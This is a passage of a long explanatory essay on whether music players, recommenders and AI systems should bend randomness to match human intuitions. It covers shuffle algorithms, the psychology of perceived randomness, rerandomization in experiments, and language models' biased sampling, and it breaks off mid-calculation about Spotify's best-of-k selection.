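# Should AI systems bend true randomness to match human intuitions about chance?

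## What does it mean to bend randomness?

The shuffle button on a music player puts a playlist's songs in random order. Sometimes three songs by one artist play in a row, and the listener complains that the shuffle isn't random. Spotify's *How to shuffle songs?* (2014), a post by the company's engineers, describes such complaints from a time when Spotify's shuffle made every order of a playlist equally likely. The listeners did hear these runs, but they were wrong to conclude that the shuffle wasn't random, because random orders often contain them. If a playlist has 20 songs, four each by five artists, about one in four of the possible orders has three or more songs by the same artist in a row.

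Designers of music players, recommendation systems and games have often answered such complaints with accommodations, which are deliberate changes to a random process, its output or its stated odds to fit what people expect of chance.

### Random processes and random-looking output

A random process produces outcomes according to stated probabilities, even if a particular result doesn't look random. Output is random-looking if people judge it to be random, regardless of how it was produced. The two often occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

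A process can be random even when its outcome doesn't look random. Eagle's philosophical survey, *Probability and Randomness*, gives the example of a hundred tosses of a fair coin. A hundred heads has the same chance as any particular jumble of heads and tails, 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, but only the jumble looks random. A sequence can also look random without coming from a random process. Griffiths, Daniels and colleagues point out in *Subjective randomness as statistical inference* that the binary digits of π, written as heads and tails, would strike most observers as random, though a short computer program generates them without any chance.

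In eight flips of a fair coin, HHHHHHHH and HTHTTHTT each have a probability of 1 in 256, yet most people say the mixed sequence is likelier. Griffiths and colleagues partly defend this answer. They argue that people are judging what produced the sequence. Their measure of how random a result seems compares its probability under a random process with its probability under a regular one. Suppose one coin in a thousand has two heads. After eight heads in a row, the chance that you are holding such a coin has risen to about one in five, so suspicion is reasonable. But people who underestimate how many runs a fair process produces will suspect many fair coins.

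A random process is uniform when every outcome has the same chance, as with a fair die. Its draws are independent when the result of one does not change the chances for the next. Rolls of a loaded die are not uniform, but they are still random and independent.

A shuffle makes every order of the songs equally likely, but the songs are not independent as coin flips are, because a song that has played cannot come up again. In the 20-song playlist, an artist with 4 songs has a 20% chance of playing first. Once one of those songs has played, 3 of the remaining 19 are by that artist, so the chance that the artist plays next drops to about 16%. Spotify blamed the complaints on the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome from an independent process makes the other more likely. That belief is false for coins. Similar reasoning is slightly right for a shuffled playlist, but the effect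 is far too small to rule out runs.

Software usually gets its random numbers from a pseudorandom number generator, so most of them are not strictly random. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines such a generator as a deterministic process that takes a starting value, called a seed, and outputs a sequence that appears random according to specified statistical tests. The same seed always gives the same sequence.

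In a later post, *Shuffle* (2025), Spotify calls the orders it gets from the Mersenne Twister, a widely used generator, "completely unpredictable". The documentation of the programming language Python calls the same generator "completely deterministic" and warns against using it for cryptography. Both descriptions are fair for their purpose, since a listener who doesn't know the seed cannot guess the next song, while someone who has the seed can reproduce the whole order. No listener could notice this, but the generator can never produce most orders of a list longer than 2,080 items, according to a passage of the Python documentation that a user quotes in the forum thread *Why is there mention of permutations in random.shuffle() docs?*.

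The seed becomes a weakness when someone stands to gain from predicting a draw. In June 2025, NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder announced a public service that takes its random numbers from measurements on pairs of photons, which nobody can predict even in principle. Its makers suggest using it to select jury candidates or run public lotteries. An ordinary generator with an unknown seed is good enough for a playlist.

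### Ways to bend chance

A designer can bend randomness by changing the process that generates the results. After complaints in 2014, Spotify stopped making every song order equally likely. Its shuffle instead spread each artist's songs roughly evenly through the playlist, with some random variation in the gaps.

A designer can also leave the random process unchanged and select among its results. Spotify now does this by default for paying customers. Its software generates several random orders and plays the one with the fewest recently heard songs near the front. This is best-of-k selection, or drawing k random results and keeping the one that scores best on some measure.

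The designer can instead leave the draw as it is and misstate the odds, so that the displayed odds (the probability the user sees) differ from the actual odds (the probability the system uses). According to the web essay *lie about probability*, an attack with a displayed 90% chance to hit lands about 98% of the time in most games in the strategy series Fire Emblem.

Selection is the hardest of these to judge, because every candidate comes from a fair draw. Spotify writes, "We're not changing the math behind randomness," and the draws are indeed unchanged, but selecting among them changes the probabilities of what the listener hears. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin twice, then twice more, and keeps whichever pair has one head and one tail. If the pairs tie, they keep the first. A single pair is mixed half the time, but the kept pair is mixed three quarters of the time, because it is unmixed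 only when both pairs are. Selection has raised the alternation rate, the share of steps at which the outcome changes, from 0.5 to 0.75, even though every toss was fair. Each toss in the kept pair still comes up heads half the time, so counting heads alone would not reveal the change.

Statisticians have argued for nearly a century about whether to discard a random layout and draw again, for reasons unrelated to what looks random to the public. *Valid restricted randomization for small experiments* (Bailey, 2023) gives the example of a greenhouse with nine tomato plants in a row, three each of varieties A, B and C. A random layout might come out as AAABBBCCC. If one end of the greenhouse is warmer, an apparent difference between varieties could then be due to where the plants stood. In about 22% of the possible layouts, at least one variety has all three of its plants side by side. R. A.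 Fisher and Frank Yates pointed out early on that discarding such layouts makes differences between regions of the greenhouse count more heavily towards the estimate of experimental error than towards the comparison of varieties, so the experimenter may miss a real difference in yield.

Morgan and Rubin (2012), in *Rerandomization to improve covariate balance in experiments*, are more favourable to redrawing. They note that when a trial compares two groups on ten independent background traits, there is a 40% chance that at least one trait differs "significantly" by luck alone. Rubin heard second-hand that Fisher had said he would rerandomize if the experiment had not yet started. Morgan and Rubin require the experimenter to fix the rule for rejecting a draw before drawing, and afterwards to compare the result only with assignments that the rule would have accepted. If the two groups are equal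 in size and the rule treats them alike, each participant still has a 50% chance of treatment, and the estimated effect stays unbiased. Bailey prefers to draw once from a smaller set of layouts, built so that every pair of plots has the same chance of receiving different varieties.

Both sides agree that selection changes the probabilities. They disagree about how to account for the change, and both assume that the person doing the calculation knows about it. A Spotify listener isn't calculating probabilities, so this matters little for music, but it matters much more to anyone who bets on a draw or relies on it to be impartial.

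### When nobody meant to bend it

Language models also fail to be random, though usually no designer chose to make them that way. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for a uniform random integer from 1 to 100 in 200 separate calls, and 78% of the answers were 42. When the model was asked to flip a coin, it answered heads 85% of the time. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions, with 1,000 independent requests for each, and 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution.

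These failures look like a by-product of training. They are not accommodations to human intuition, even when the answers happen to resemble what a person would say. Understanding how they arise requires knowing how a model picks a word.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 44% for "all", 33% for "the", 15% for "your" and 8% for "that". The software can then take the most likely token every time, in which case the same prompt always gives the same text. More often it samples, which means it draws a token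 at random according to these probabilities. It then adds the token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position.

Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the list before the draw. If option *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

so that *p*ᵢ is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*). Suppose that the only options are heads, with a score of 1.73, and tails, with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, exp(1.73) is about 5.6 and exp(0) is 1, which gives heads 5.6 parts in 6.6, or 85%. At a temperature of 2 the score for heads shrinks to 0.865, and its probability falls to 70%. Higher temperatures bring the two closer together, but as long as the scores differ, no finite temperature makes them equal.

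A model that answers heads 85% of the time may well be running a random process, since the software does draw from a list, but the probabilities on that list are wrong for a fair coin. The flips may also not be independent. Separate requests with the same prompt are separate draws, but if a model writes twenty flips in one reply, the probabilities for each flip depend on the flips already written.

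### How far from fair

Saying how wrong a list is takes a measure. A common one is total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to be moved to turn one distribution into another. To compute it, take the difference in probability for each outcome, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the total:

$$TV = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

A coin that lands heads 85% of the time differs from a fair coin by 0.35 for heads and 0.35 for tails, so the distance, which is half the sum, is 0.35. Moving 35 percentage points from heads to tails would make the coin fair. Identical distributions have a distance of 0, and distributions with no outcome in common have a distance of 1. In GPT-4o's sampled answers, 42 appears 78% of the time instead of 1%, so their distance from uniform is at least 0.77.

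Real samples never score exactly 0. Ansari (2026) ran 200,000 draws from a cryptographic generator through this calculation in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, a study of how models choose numbers. The distance was 0.004, about what sampling noise would produce.

The measure depends on what counts as an outcome. The distances below are measured from a fair coin, first for single tosses and then for pairs.

| Procedure | Chance of heads on one toss | Distance, single tosses | Distance, pairs |
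|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Coin that favours heads | 85% | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Best of two fair pairs, mixed pair preferred | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Strict alternation from a random start | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |

A sequence of coin tosses that strictly alternates between heads and tails passes any test that looks at one toss at a time, but anyone who has seen one toss can predict the next with certainty. Many adjustments made to suit human intuition also change runs and repeats. For example, a music player can still play every song but change how the songs follow one another. A company can therefore truthfully say that each item has an equal chance even when it has bent the draw.

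The listener who heard three songs in a row by the same artist mistook a fair shuffle for a broken one. Spotify could have explained the mistake and left the shuffle alone, but it changed the shuffle to match what listeners expected. That change probably does little harm. It would be harder to say the same about changing a slot machine, a lottery for school places, or a coin toss that two people have asked an AI assistant to make to settle a dispute. These cases raise the question of how a system should treat people whose idea of chance is wrong.

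## What do people expect chance to look like?

The listeners who complained about Spotify's shuffle expected chance to spread songs out. Psychologists have found the same expectation since the 1950s, mostly in experiments with coin flips. People expect a fair coin to switch between heads and tails more often than it does. When they see the runs that a fair coin produces, many suspect that something other than chance caused them.

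### Streaks and small samples

If someone keeps flipping a fair coin, the share of heads tends to get closer to one half. Mathematicians call this the law of large numbers. In 1971 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman wrote that people act as if it applied to small numbers too, and named this belief the law of small numbers. *The Mathematical Anatomy of the Gambler's Fallacy*, in the statistics magazine Chance, explains that they saw the gambler's fallacy as a result of this belief. Someone who thinks every short stretch of flips must come out roughly even will expect tails to catch up after four heads.

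After a run of heads, the share of heads can move back toward half without any extra tails. Suppose the first ten flips all come up heads. The next 1,000 flips should give about 500 heads, for a total of about 510 in 1,010 flips, or 50.5%. The first ten flips hardly affect the share because they are such a small part of the total.

People also expect short sequences to look disorderly. In a 1972 experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people thought that among families with six children, the birth order GBGBBG was more common than BBBGGG, though both have three girls and three boys and are equally likely. Kahneman and Tversky called this local representativeness, the expectation that even a short stretch will have the balance and irregularity of a very long one.

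The clustering illusion is the mistake of seeing a meaningful pattern in runs or clumps that chance alone produces. A standard example is the bombing of London in the Second World War, when people believed that the pattern of hits could not be random. Falk and Konold (1997), in *Making Sense of Randomness*, compare this with an experiment with grids of 100 black and white squares. In one grid, neighbouring squares differed in colour 51% of the time, about what chance gives. People found it less random than a grid in which neighbours differed 63% of the time. The single-colour patches in the first grid looked too big to be accidental.

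The hot-hand belief is that a basketball player who has just scored is more likely to score with the next shot. It seems to contradict the gambler's fallacy, which predicts that a streak will end. Which one people believe depends partly on what they think produced the streak. They tend to expect streaks from coins and roulette wheels to end, and streaks by human performers to continue. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Waking sleeping numbers with your hot hand*, people expect a hot hand when they compare human performance with chance, but can show the gambler's fallacy even about human performance when they aren't given an alternative to compare it with.

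Falk and Konold trace both beliefs to people misjudging ordinary runs as too long. Casino gamblers in one interview study believed in luck as something separate from chance and skill, and they thought it made streaks of wins and losses longer than chance would.

### How much switching looks random

*The perception of randomness* (Bar-Hillel and Wagenaar, 1991) divides the experiments into judgment tasks, in which people choose the sequence that looks most like coin tosses, and production tasks, in which they make up a sequence themselves. Production tasks are harder to interpret because a person may know what chance looks like but be limited by memory or attention when trying to imitate it, just as many people can recognise a face that they cannot draw.

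People expect random sequences to alternate more than they do, and by about the same amount whether they are making up sequences or judging them. Falk and Konold converted the results of earlier studies to alternation rates, the share of outcomes that differ from the one before. A fair coin has an expected rate of 0.5. When people made up sequences, the average rate was between 0.56 and 0.63. When people judged sequences, the ones they found most random mostly had rates between 0.57 and 0.65, and in one study between 0.7 and 0.8. In another experiment, people were more likely to accept a sequence as random if another person had made it up than if a random process had produced it. In a 1962 study, a researcher showed participants a supposedly random sequence of 49 outcomes that switched 81% of the time, and all of them thought it was random. Falk and Konold suspect that the researcher had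 made it up.

In Falk and Konold's experiment, 97 volunteers rated how likely each of ten sequences of 21 Xs and Os was to have come from a fair coin. The sequences had alternation rates from 0.1 to 1, and the ratings were highest for rates of 0.6 and 0.7. Sequences that switched too often also looked more random than sequences that switched too rarely by the same amount, although both are equally predictable from one symbol to the next.

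Falk and Konold think people judge randomness by how hard a sequence is to take in. Another 80 volunteers memorised the same sequences, and those with rates of 0.6 and 0.7 again took the longest. The average time to memorise a sequence had a correlation of 0.94 with its average randomness rating, compared with 0.63 for a standard measure of how hard it is to predict each symbol from the one before.

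They also devised a score for difficulty. They split each sequence into runs of one symbol, worth one point each, and stretches of strict alternation, worth two, using the split with the lowest total. HHHHHHHH scores 1 and HTHTHTHT scores 2. HTHTTHTT scores 5 because it splits into HTHT, THT and T. The score had a correlation of 0.95 with the ratings. All these correlations compare averages for ten alternation rates, so they are little guide to how any one person judges.

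Sequences that switch often usually have short runs, so these experiments don't show whether people respond to the switching or to the run length. Scholl and Greifeneder (2011) separated the two in *Disentangling the effects of alternation rate and maximum run length on judgments*. For example, HHHTH and HHTTH both switch on half of their steps, but their longest runs are three and two. The study combined alternation rates of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 with longest runs of three, four and five in sequences of 21 symbols, and 32 students each rated 72 sequences. Three students gave every sequence the highest rating, presumably because they knew that a coin had produced them all. To the rest, sequences that switched more looked more random, and the longest run had little or no effect of its own.

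The length of the longest run changed the effect of switching in a second experiment, in which 46 students judged sequences of 39 symbols. When the longest run was four, they were clearly more inclined to call a sequence random if it switched more often. When the longest run was six, they showed no such tendency. Scholl and Greifeneder attribute this to people noticing a long run and paying less attention to everything else. Their results suggest that breaking up only the longest run will do less to make a sequence look random than making the whole sequence switch more often. But no run in either experiment was longer than six, so the results don't show that fifteen heads in a row would go unnoticed.

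### How often a fair coin produces a long run

People who make up 100 coin flips usually avoid runs of five or more identical results. Any five given flips have only a 1 in 16 chance of all matching, because the last four have to match the first. But a run can start at many points in a longer sequence, so 20 flips include a run of five or more about 46% of the time.

The easiest way to work this out is to count the sequences that have no such run. Let *N*(*n*) be the number of sequences of *n* flips in which no run is longer than four. Each of these sequences ends in a run of one, two, three or four identical faces. Removing that last run leaves a shorter sequence that also has no run longer than four. There is only one way to put the last run back, since it has to show the opposite face from the flip before it. So for any *n* above four,

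$$N(n) = N(n-1) + N(n-2) + N(n-3) + N(n-4)$$

A sequence of four flips or fewer cannot contain a run of five, so the first four values are simply 2, 4, 8 and 16. Adding them gives *N*(5) = 30, which is right, because only HHHHH and TTTTT drop out of the 32 possible sequences. Continuing in the same way gives *N*(10) = 802 and *N*(20) = 567,906. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences of 20 flips, so the chance of at least one run of five or more is

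$$1 - \frac{567{,}906}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.458$$

The table compares a fair coin with a process that switches 60% of the time, which is roughly what people think chance looks like.

| Number of flips | Run of five or more, fair coin | Run of five or more, 60% switching |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 3% |
| 10 | 22% | 10% |
| 20 | 46% | 24% |
| 100 | 97% | 80% |

Someone who thinks coin flips normally switch between heads and tails 60% of the time will see runs of five in 20 flips about twice as often as they expect. In 100 flips, according to Chance, it would be rare not to get one, and even a run of seven or more is more likely than not.

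### Gamblers, judges and a missing number

The same expectations affect decisions outside the laboratory. Scholl and Greifeneder describe casino data that Rachel Croson and James Sundali published in 2005. Gamblers were more likely to bet against a run than with it after five or more identical outcomes, but not after shorter runs.

Lottery players have long bet on numbers they think are "due" because they haven't come up recently. Pierre-Simon de Laplace described the habit among players of the French lottery about 200 years ago. More recently, the number 53 failed to come up in an Italian state lottery for more than a year and a half. More people bet on it as the wait went on, although it was no more likely to be drawn than at the start. By the time it appeared, after 183 draws, many players were heavily in debt, some had gone bankrupt, and a few had killed themselves.

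Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) looked for the gambler's fallacy among asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires, who all decide one case after another. If the merits of successive cases are unrelated, the decisions should be unrelated too. Yet after deciding one way, people in all three groups were slightly less likely to decide the same way in the next case. The researchers think the gambler's fallacy is the best explanation. A judge who expects good and bad claims to alternate will be more sceptical of a claim after granting the previous one. But the researchers could not rule out a contrast effect, in which a strong case makes the next one look weak.

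The mistake can be harmless or do serious harm. A gambler who bets on tails after five heads, at even odds and with the usual stake, loses nothing by it, since tails is as good a bet as heads. The Italian players were ruined because they kept raising their stakes. An asylum seeker whose hearing follows a successful one may be denied asylum because the judge makes this mistake.

### Are these expectations unreasonable?

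Five heads in a row do not make a coin more likely to land tails next. But several researchers have argued that people who expect too much switching between heads and tails are responding sensibly to a hard problem, or to their limited experience of chance.

Williams and Griffiths (2013), in *Why are people bad at detecting randomness?*, argue that it is hard for anyone to recognise a random process from its results. A fair coin is a special case among all possible coins, and a biased coin can easily give results that look fair. Suppose a coin is either fair or has some unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Ten heads in 20 flips is the strongest evidence for the fair coin that 20 flips can give, but it is only 3.7 times as likely with that coin as with the other. Twenty heads is about 50,000 times as likely with the coin of unknown bias.

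Switching is just as hard to judge. If 20 flips switch between heads and tails nine times, the sequence is only 1.8 times as likely to come from a fair coin as from a process that switches 60% of the time. A person with the wrong idea of chance can therefore watch many coin flips without seeing clear evidence against it.

This explains why people make mistakes, but not why the mistakes mostly go in one direction. Griffiths and colleagues propose that how random a sequence looks depends on which regular processes a person considers as alternatives. If people expect regular processes to repeat outcomes more than alternate them, repetition will look less random than an equal amount of alternation. Falk and Konold describe an argument by the psychologist Yaakov Kareev that it makes sense to be alert to repetition. When one outcome is more common than the other, as is usual outside games of chance,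 a tendency to repeat can become strong enough to make the next outcome almost certain, but a tendency to alternate cannot.

Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren proposed in 2009 that people learn what to expect from chance by seeing short sequences of truly random events. *Who "Believes" in the Gambler's Fallacy and Why?* (Farmer, Warren and Hahn, 2017) explains the idea with the patterns HHHH and HHHT. Each has a 1 in 16 chance of coming up in four flips. In 20 flips, however, HHHT appears at least once about 75% of the time and HHHH only about 48% of the time.

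The two patterns are equally common on average, with about 1.06 appearances each in 20 flips, but HHHH can overlap with itself. Five heads in a row contain it twice, and six contain it three times. Because its appearances come in bunches, more sequences lack HHHH than lack the other pattern. Someone who has only watched short sequences is therefore right to remember HHHH as missing more often. They would still be wrong to conclude that tails is more likely after three heads, since the next flip is heads half the time.

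Farmer and colleagues tested whether seeing longer uninterrupted stretches of coin flips changes what people expect chance to look like. They showed 118 people the same 200 random flips, divided into two blocks of 100, 20 blocks of ten, or 40 blocks of five, with a pause of about a second between blocks. Longer blocks give people more chances to see a long run without interruption. Before seeing the flips, participants had made up sequences that switched between heads and tails about 60% of the time. They had typically produced HHHT twice as often as HHHH, counting the same patterns with heads and tails swapped. Afterwards, the ratio of HHHH to HHHT rose by 0.35, to 0.77, in the group that saw blocks of 100, but by only 0.05, to 0.45, in the group that saw blocks of five. The switching rate that people judged most random also moved towards 50% in the groups that saw blocks of 100 and ten,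 but not significantly in the group that saw blocks of five.

Reimers, Donkin and Le Pelley (2018), in *Perceptions of randomness in binary sequences*, tested the proposal more directly. They asked 149 people how likely patterns were to appear at least once in a longer series of flips, such as a pattern of four in 20 flips. This is the probability that people are supposed to have picked up from experience. Participants judged HHHT less likely than HHTH, although HHHT is more likely. For patterns of four flips, the balance of heads and tails, the alternation rate, and Falk and Konold's difficulty score together explained 97.7% of the variation in the average estimates, and adding the true probabilities did not improve the fit.

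Paying people for good answers did not change this much. In a second experiment, 151 people earned a cent each time a pattern they had chosen turned up in 20 simulated flips. The true probabilities helped predict their choices only when one of the options was five identical faces in a row. That pattern is the least likely to appear, but it also looks the least random. In a third experiment, more than 3,000 people each predicted which of two patterns would come up first, with a small bonus for being right. They were right 51.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

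These results are compatible with those of Farmer and colleagues. People don't seem to keep track of how often particular patterns appear, but they can still learn that runs are common by watching a long, unbroken series of flips. Griffiths and colleagues cite a 1986 study in which people lost their biases after learning about the statistics of random sequences, so what looks random to people can change.

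### A correction to the hot-hand studies

Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky reported in 1985 that basketball players' hits and misses looked much like coin flips, and psychologists took the hot hand as a standard example of an illusion. Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo later found a problem with how such studies measured streaks. The problem appears even in three coin flips, when one measures how often a head follows a head.

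| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share of those flips that are heads |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 100% |
| HHT | 2 | 50% |
| HTH | 1 | 0% |
| HTT | 1 | 0% |
| THH | 1 | 100% |
| THT | 1 | 0% |
| TTH | 0 | none to count |
| TTT | 0 | none to count |

All eight sequences are equally likely. Together they contain eight flips that follow a head, and four of those are heads, so a head follows a head half the time, as it should. But the average of the six percentages is only 42%, because it gives each sequence's percentage equal weight. The two heads that follow heads in HHH count no more than the single tail in HTT, so the average understates how often heads repeat.

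If researchers calculate each player's hit rate after a streak of hits and then average over players, the result will be too low in the same way. The effect is smaller in longer records, but a player without a hot hand should still appear to shoot slightly worse after a streak of hits. A player who shoots equally well after hits and after misses is therefore doing better after hits than chance predicts. Reimers and colleagues say that the evidence that seemed to show the hot hand was a fallacy suggests that it may not be one.

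Fans may still exaggerate how hot a player gets. The correction also doesn't justify the gambler's fallacy, because a fair coin has no hot or cold periods. It does show that statisticians can misjudge streaks too, and that psychologists should calculate the right answer before calling a belief irrational.

### A computer search for a better theory

In 2026 there was still no agreed theory of what makes a sequence look random. In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) gave the problem to AI agents. Their system, Auto-Psych, started with four existing theories, each a computer program that predicts people's choices. It picked the pairs of sequences on which the theories' predictions differed most, recruited people online to say which of each pair looked more random, and wrote new theories to explain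 the choices the old ones had predicted wrongly. Over nine experiments, 359 people made 23,104 choices.

In each of its three runs, the search found a theory that predicted the choices much better than any of the original four. Each score below measures how badly a theory fits the choices, plus a penalty for each adjustable number in the theory, so lower is better.

| Theory | What makes a sequence look random | Score |
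|---|---|---|
| Best theory from the search | It switches about as often as that person expects, with balanced heads and tails and no long streak | 21,539 |
| Local representativeness | It is balanced and irregular, both as a whole and in each short stretch | 26,878 |
| Regularity detection | A fair coin explains it better than a regular process does | 27,830 |
| Encoding difficulty | It is hard to split into a few simple pieces | 29,170 |
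| Finite experience | It is likely to turn up somewhere in 20 flips | 30,378 |

The theory that came last is based on Hahn and Warren's proposal, and its poor result agrees with the experiments by Reimers and colleagues. However, Prystawski and colleagues had to adapt all four theories to a common format, which may have left out part of this one. The search also tested only how people judge sequences, not whether experience changes their judgment, so it doesn't contradict the experiment by Farmer and colleagues.

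The winning theory has 17 adjustable numbers for the whole group and six more for each person, while none of the original theories has more than seven in all. The researchers could remove only a few parts, one at a time, before its predictions got worse. Much of the complexity comes from differences between people, who each have their own preferred alternation rate and tolerance for long streaks. These differences could be one reason the longest run had so little effect on average in Scholl and Greifeneder's experiments. They also mean that a shuffle designed to look random to the average listener will still look wrong to some.

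### Mistaken about chance, or fond of variety?

A listener who hears three songs in a row by the same artist might mistakenly think the shuffle is broken, or might just want to hear something else. The second reaction is a preference rather than a mistake about chance, so even a statistician who knows how often such runs occur can have it.

It is often hard to tell from people's choices whether they believe in the gambler's fallacy. Farmer and colleagues asked participants what they would bet on after a fair coin had landed heads five times in a row, and 80% said tails. But three quarters of those people also said that heads and tails were equally likely. They may have followed a feeling they knew was wrong, or picked tails because the choice made no difference. Only 27 of the 118 participants said that tails was more likely, and those 27 did not alternate between heads and tails any more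 than the others when they made up sequences. A high alternation rate is therefore poor evidence that someone believes in the gambler's fallacy.

The paid experiments by Reimers and colleagues are better evidence of mistaken beliefs. Participants had no obvious reason to prefer one pattern of heads and tails to another unless they thought it would win. They still chose the pattern that looked more random, even when it was less likely.

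Explaining how a fair shuffle works could help show whether people who complain about a music player's shuffle misunderstand chance or like variety. Listeners who had only misunderstood chance should stop thinking the shuffle is broken. Listeners who like variety should still want the artists spread out, and should be just as happy if the button says "mix artists" instead of "shuffle". Many people probably have both reasons for complaining, but the coin experiments cannot show how many because they measured judgments and bets, not enjoyment.

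It makes sense to want variety in songs, because people hear them one after another and can get bored. But a lottery player gains nothing when this week's winning number differs from last week's, so someone who wants a lottery to avoid repeats has most likely misunderstood chance.

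## How do music players and recommenders adjust chance?

CD changers could already play songs out of order, but shuffling became a selling point in January 2005, when Apple launched the iPod Shuffle, a small, screenless player built around the feature. Listeners complained that songs by the same artist kept turning up together. That September, Apple (2005) announced Smart Shuffle, an iTunes setting that let people change the "randomness" of their shuffled songs by choosing how likely songs from one artist or album were to play close together. Popular Science's *A brief history of shuffling your songs, from Apple to Adele* quotes Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, explaining the change: "we're making it less random to make it feel more random."

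Apple let each listener decide. Spotify changed its shuffle for everyone in 2014, had returned to an ordinary one by about 2020, and made a different adjustment the default in 2025. An unadjusted shuffle is the simplest baseline for seeing how these adjustments change the odds.

### A fair shuffle

From its launch until 2014, Spotify used the Fisher-Yates shuffle, which Fisher and Yates published in 1938 as a pencil-and-paper method. *The intuition behind Fisher-Yates shuffling* (2010) compares it to taking balls out of a hat without looking and laying them in a line. Every ball has the same chance of being first, every remaining ball the same chance of being second, and so on until the hat is empty.

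A computer can do this without a second list. Suppose the playlist is A, B, C, D. The software picks one of the four positions at random, say the second, and swaps that song with the last one, giving A, D, C, B. B now stays where it is. The software then picks one of the first three positions, say the first, and swaps that song with the third, giving C, D, A, B. Finally, it picks one of the first two positions. If it picks the second, D stays put and the order remains C, D, A, B. The chance of these picks is 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 1 in 24. There are 24 possible orders, and each results from exactly one sequence of picks, so all are equally likely.

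A small programming mistake can make some orders more likely than others. If the software picks from the whole list at every step, three songs give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely sequences of picks but only six orders. Since 27 isn't divisible by six, the orders can't be equally likely. Three come up 5 times in 27 and the other three 4 times in 27.

### Spreading the artists out

Spotify based its 2014 method on one by the programmer Martin Fiedler. In his 2007 blog post *The art of shuffling music*, Fiedler complained that ordinary shuffles are "too random". He ran a fair shuffle once on 32 tracks from three genres and got four tracks of one genre in a row and a stretch of eight tracks without any from another. By his count, about 80% of fair shuffles had a flaw of this kind. His alternative shuffles each genre separately, pads the shorter lists with blanks at roughly regular intervals, then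 merges the lists one position at a time.

Spotify found this complicated and sometimes slow, and replaced the blanks with positions along a line. Its software does the following:

1. It shuffles each artist's songs among themselves.
2. It spaces them along a line that stands for the whole playlist. Four songs would sit about 25% of the line apart, but the software varies each gap at random between about 20% and 30%.
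3. It shifts each artist's songs by a random offset. Otherwise every artist's first song would land at the very beginning.
4. It puts all the songs together and plays them in order of position.

Suppose artist A has four songs, which land 8%, 35%, 58% and 83% of the way along the line. B has two, at 21% and 74%, and C has one, at 55%. The playlist then runs A, B, A, C, A, B, A. But the software places each artist's songs without checking the others, so C's song could just as well have landed at 15%. The order would then be A, C, B, A, A, B, A, with two songs by A in a row. The programmer Ruud van Asseldonk points out in *An algorithm for shuffling playlists* that both Fiedler's method and Spotify's can play an artist twice in a row when another order would have avoided it.

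Longer runs are much rarer than in a fair shuffle. In the playlist of 20 songs by five artists, about a quarter of fair shuffles have three songs in a row by one artist. Spotify's 2014 method can't produce such a run if the gaps between an artist's songs stay between 20% and 30% of the line. This is because three songs by one artist would span at least 40% of the line, and each of the other artists has a song in every 30% stretch.

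*Cluster Diffusing Shuffles* (Su, 2020) gives a formula for the gaps that a fair shuffle leaves between songs by the same artist. Short gaps are the most likely. If an artist has four songs, about 19% of the gaps between them cover less than 5% of the playlist. Listeners are therefore right that songs by one artist often play close together, but this doesn't mean the shuffle is unfair.

The 2014 method also changed the odds for individual songs. Su, who got details of the method from its author, Lukáš Poláček, describes the line as a circle that the software turns by a random amount for each artist. If a playlist has three songs by one artist and one by another, the three songs divide the circle into three roughly equal gaps. The single song plays first only if it falls in the same gap as the starting point (a chance of about 1 in 3) and comes after that point (a chance of 1 in 2). It therefore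 opens the playlist about one time in six, compared with one in four for a fair shuffle. It is also less likely to come last, and more likely to come second or third.

### Random again, and then fewer repeats

In November 2025, Spotify wrote that its shuffle had been plainly random "for the last 5 years". If so, the company had dropped its 2014 spacing method by about the end of 2020, and listeners' complaints over those five years were about a fair shuffle. People often say that Spotify hasn't shuffled randomly since 2014. Popular Science described the 2014 method as current in late 2021, and Tom Rocks Maths' 2025 essay *When Random Isn't Good Enough* tells readers that they are right to suspect the shuffle.

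The essay supports its argument with a simulation that uses made-up weights to favour some songs over others. It concludes that someone who plays 20 songs at a time from a list of 50 could need 157 sessions to hear them all. That figure is too high because it adds up the waiting times for all 50 songs, as if the listener had to wait for each in turn. It should be about 14 sessions with those weights, compared with about nine for a fair shuffle.

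By 2025 listeners complained mainly about hearing the same songs day after day, rather than hearing one artist's songs close together. VICE's *Spotify Tweaked Shuffle So That You'll Hear Fewer Repeats. Thank God* describes how its writer had 7,000 saved songs and felt that Spotify kept playing the same 3% of them. A fair shuffle does produce many repeats. Someone who plays 20 songs a day from a list of 50, reshuffled each day, will on average hear eight songs from the day before.

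Spotify responded with Fewer Repeats, which generates multiple random orders and plays the one with the highest score. Each order starts with the same score and loses points for recently played songs. The deduction is larger the more recently the listener heard the song and the earlier it appears in the order. According to RouteNote's *Spotify is shaking up its shuffle to make things less repetitive*, Spotify generates hundreds of orders and also considers variety.

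### What keeping the best order does to the odds

Spotify says that this leaves the mathematics of randomness unchanged. A playlist of four songs, one of which has just played, is enough to test the claim. A fair shuffle puts that song first one time in four. Now suppose the software draws three orders and scores only the position of that song, preferring it as late as possible. The song can come first only if it comes first in all three orders, and the chance of that is

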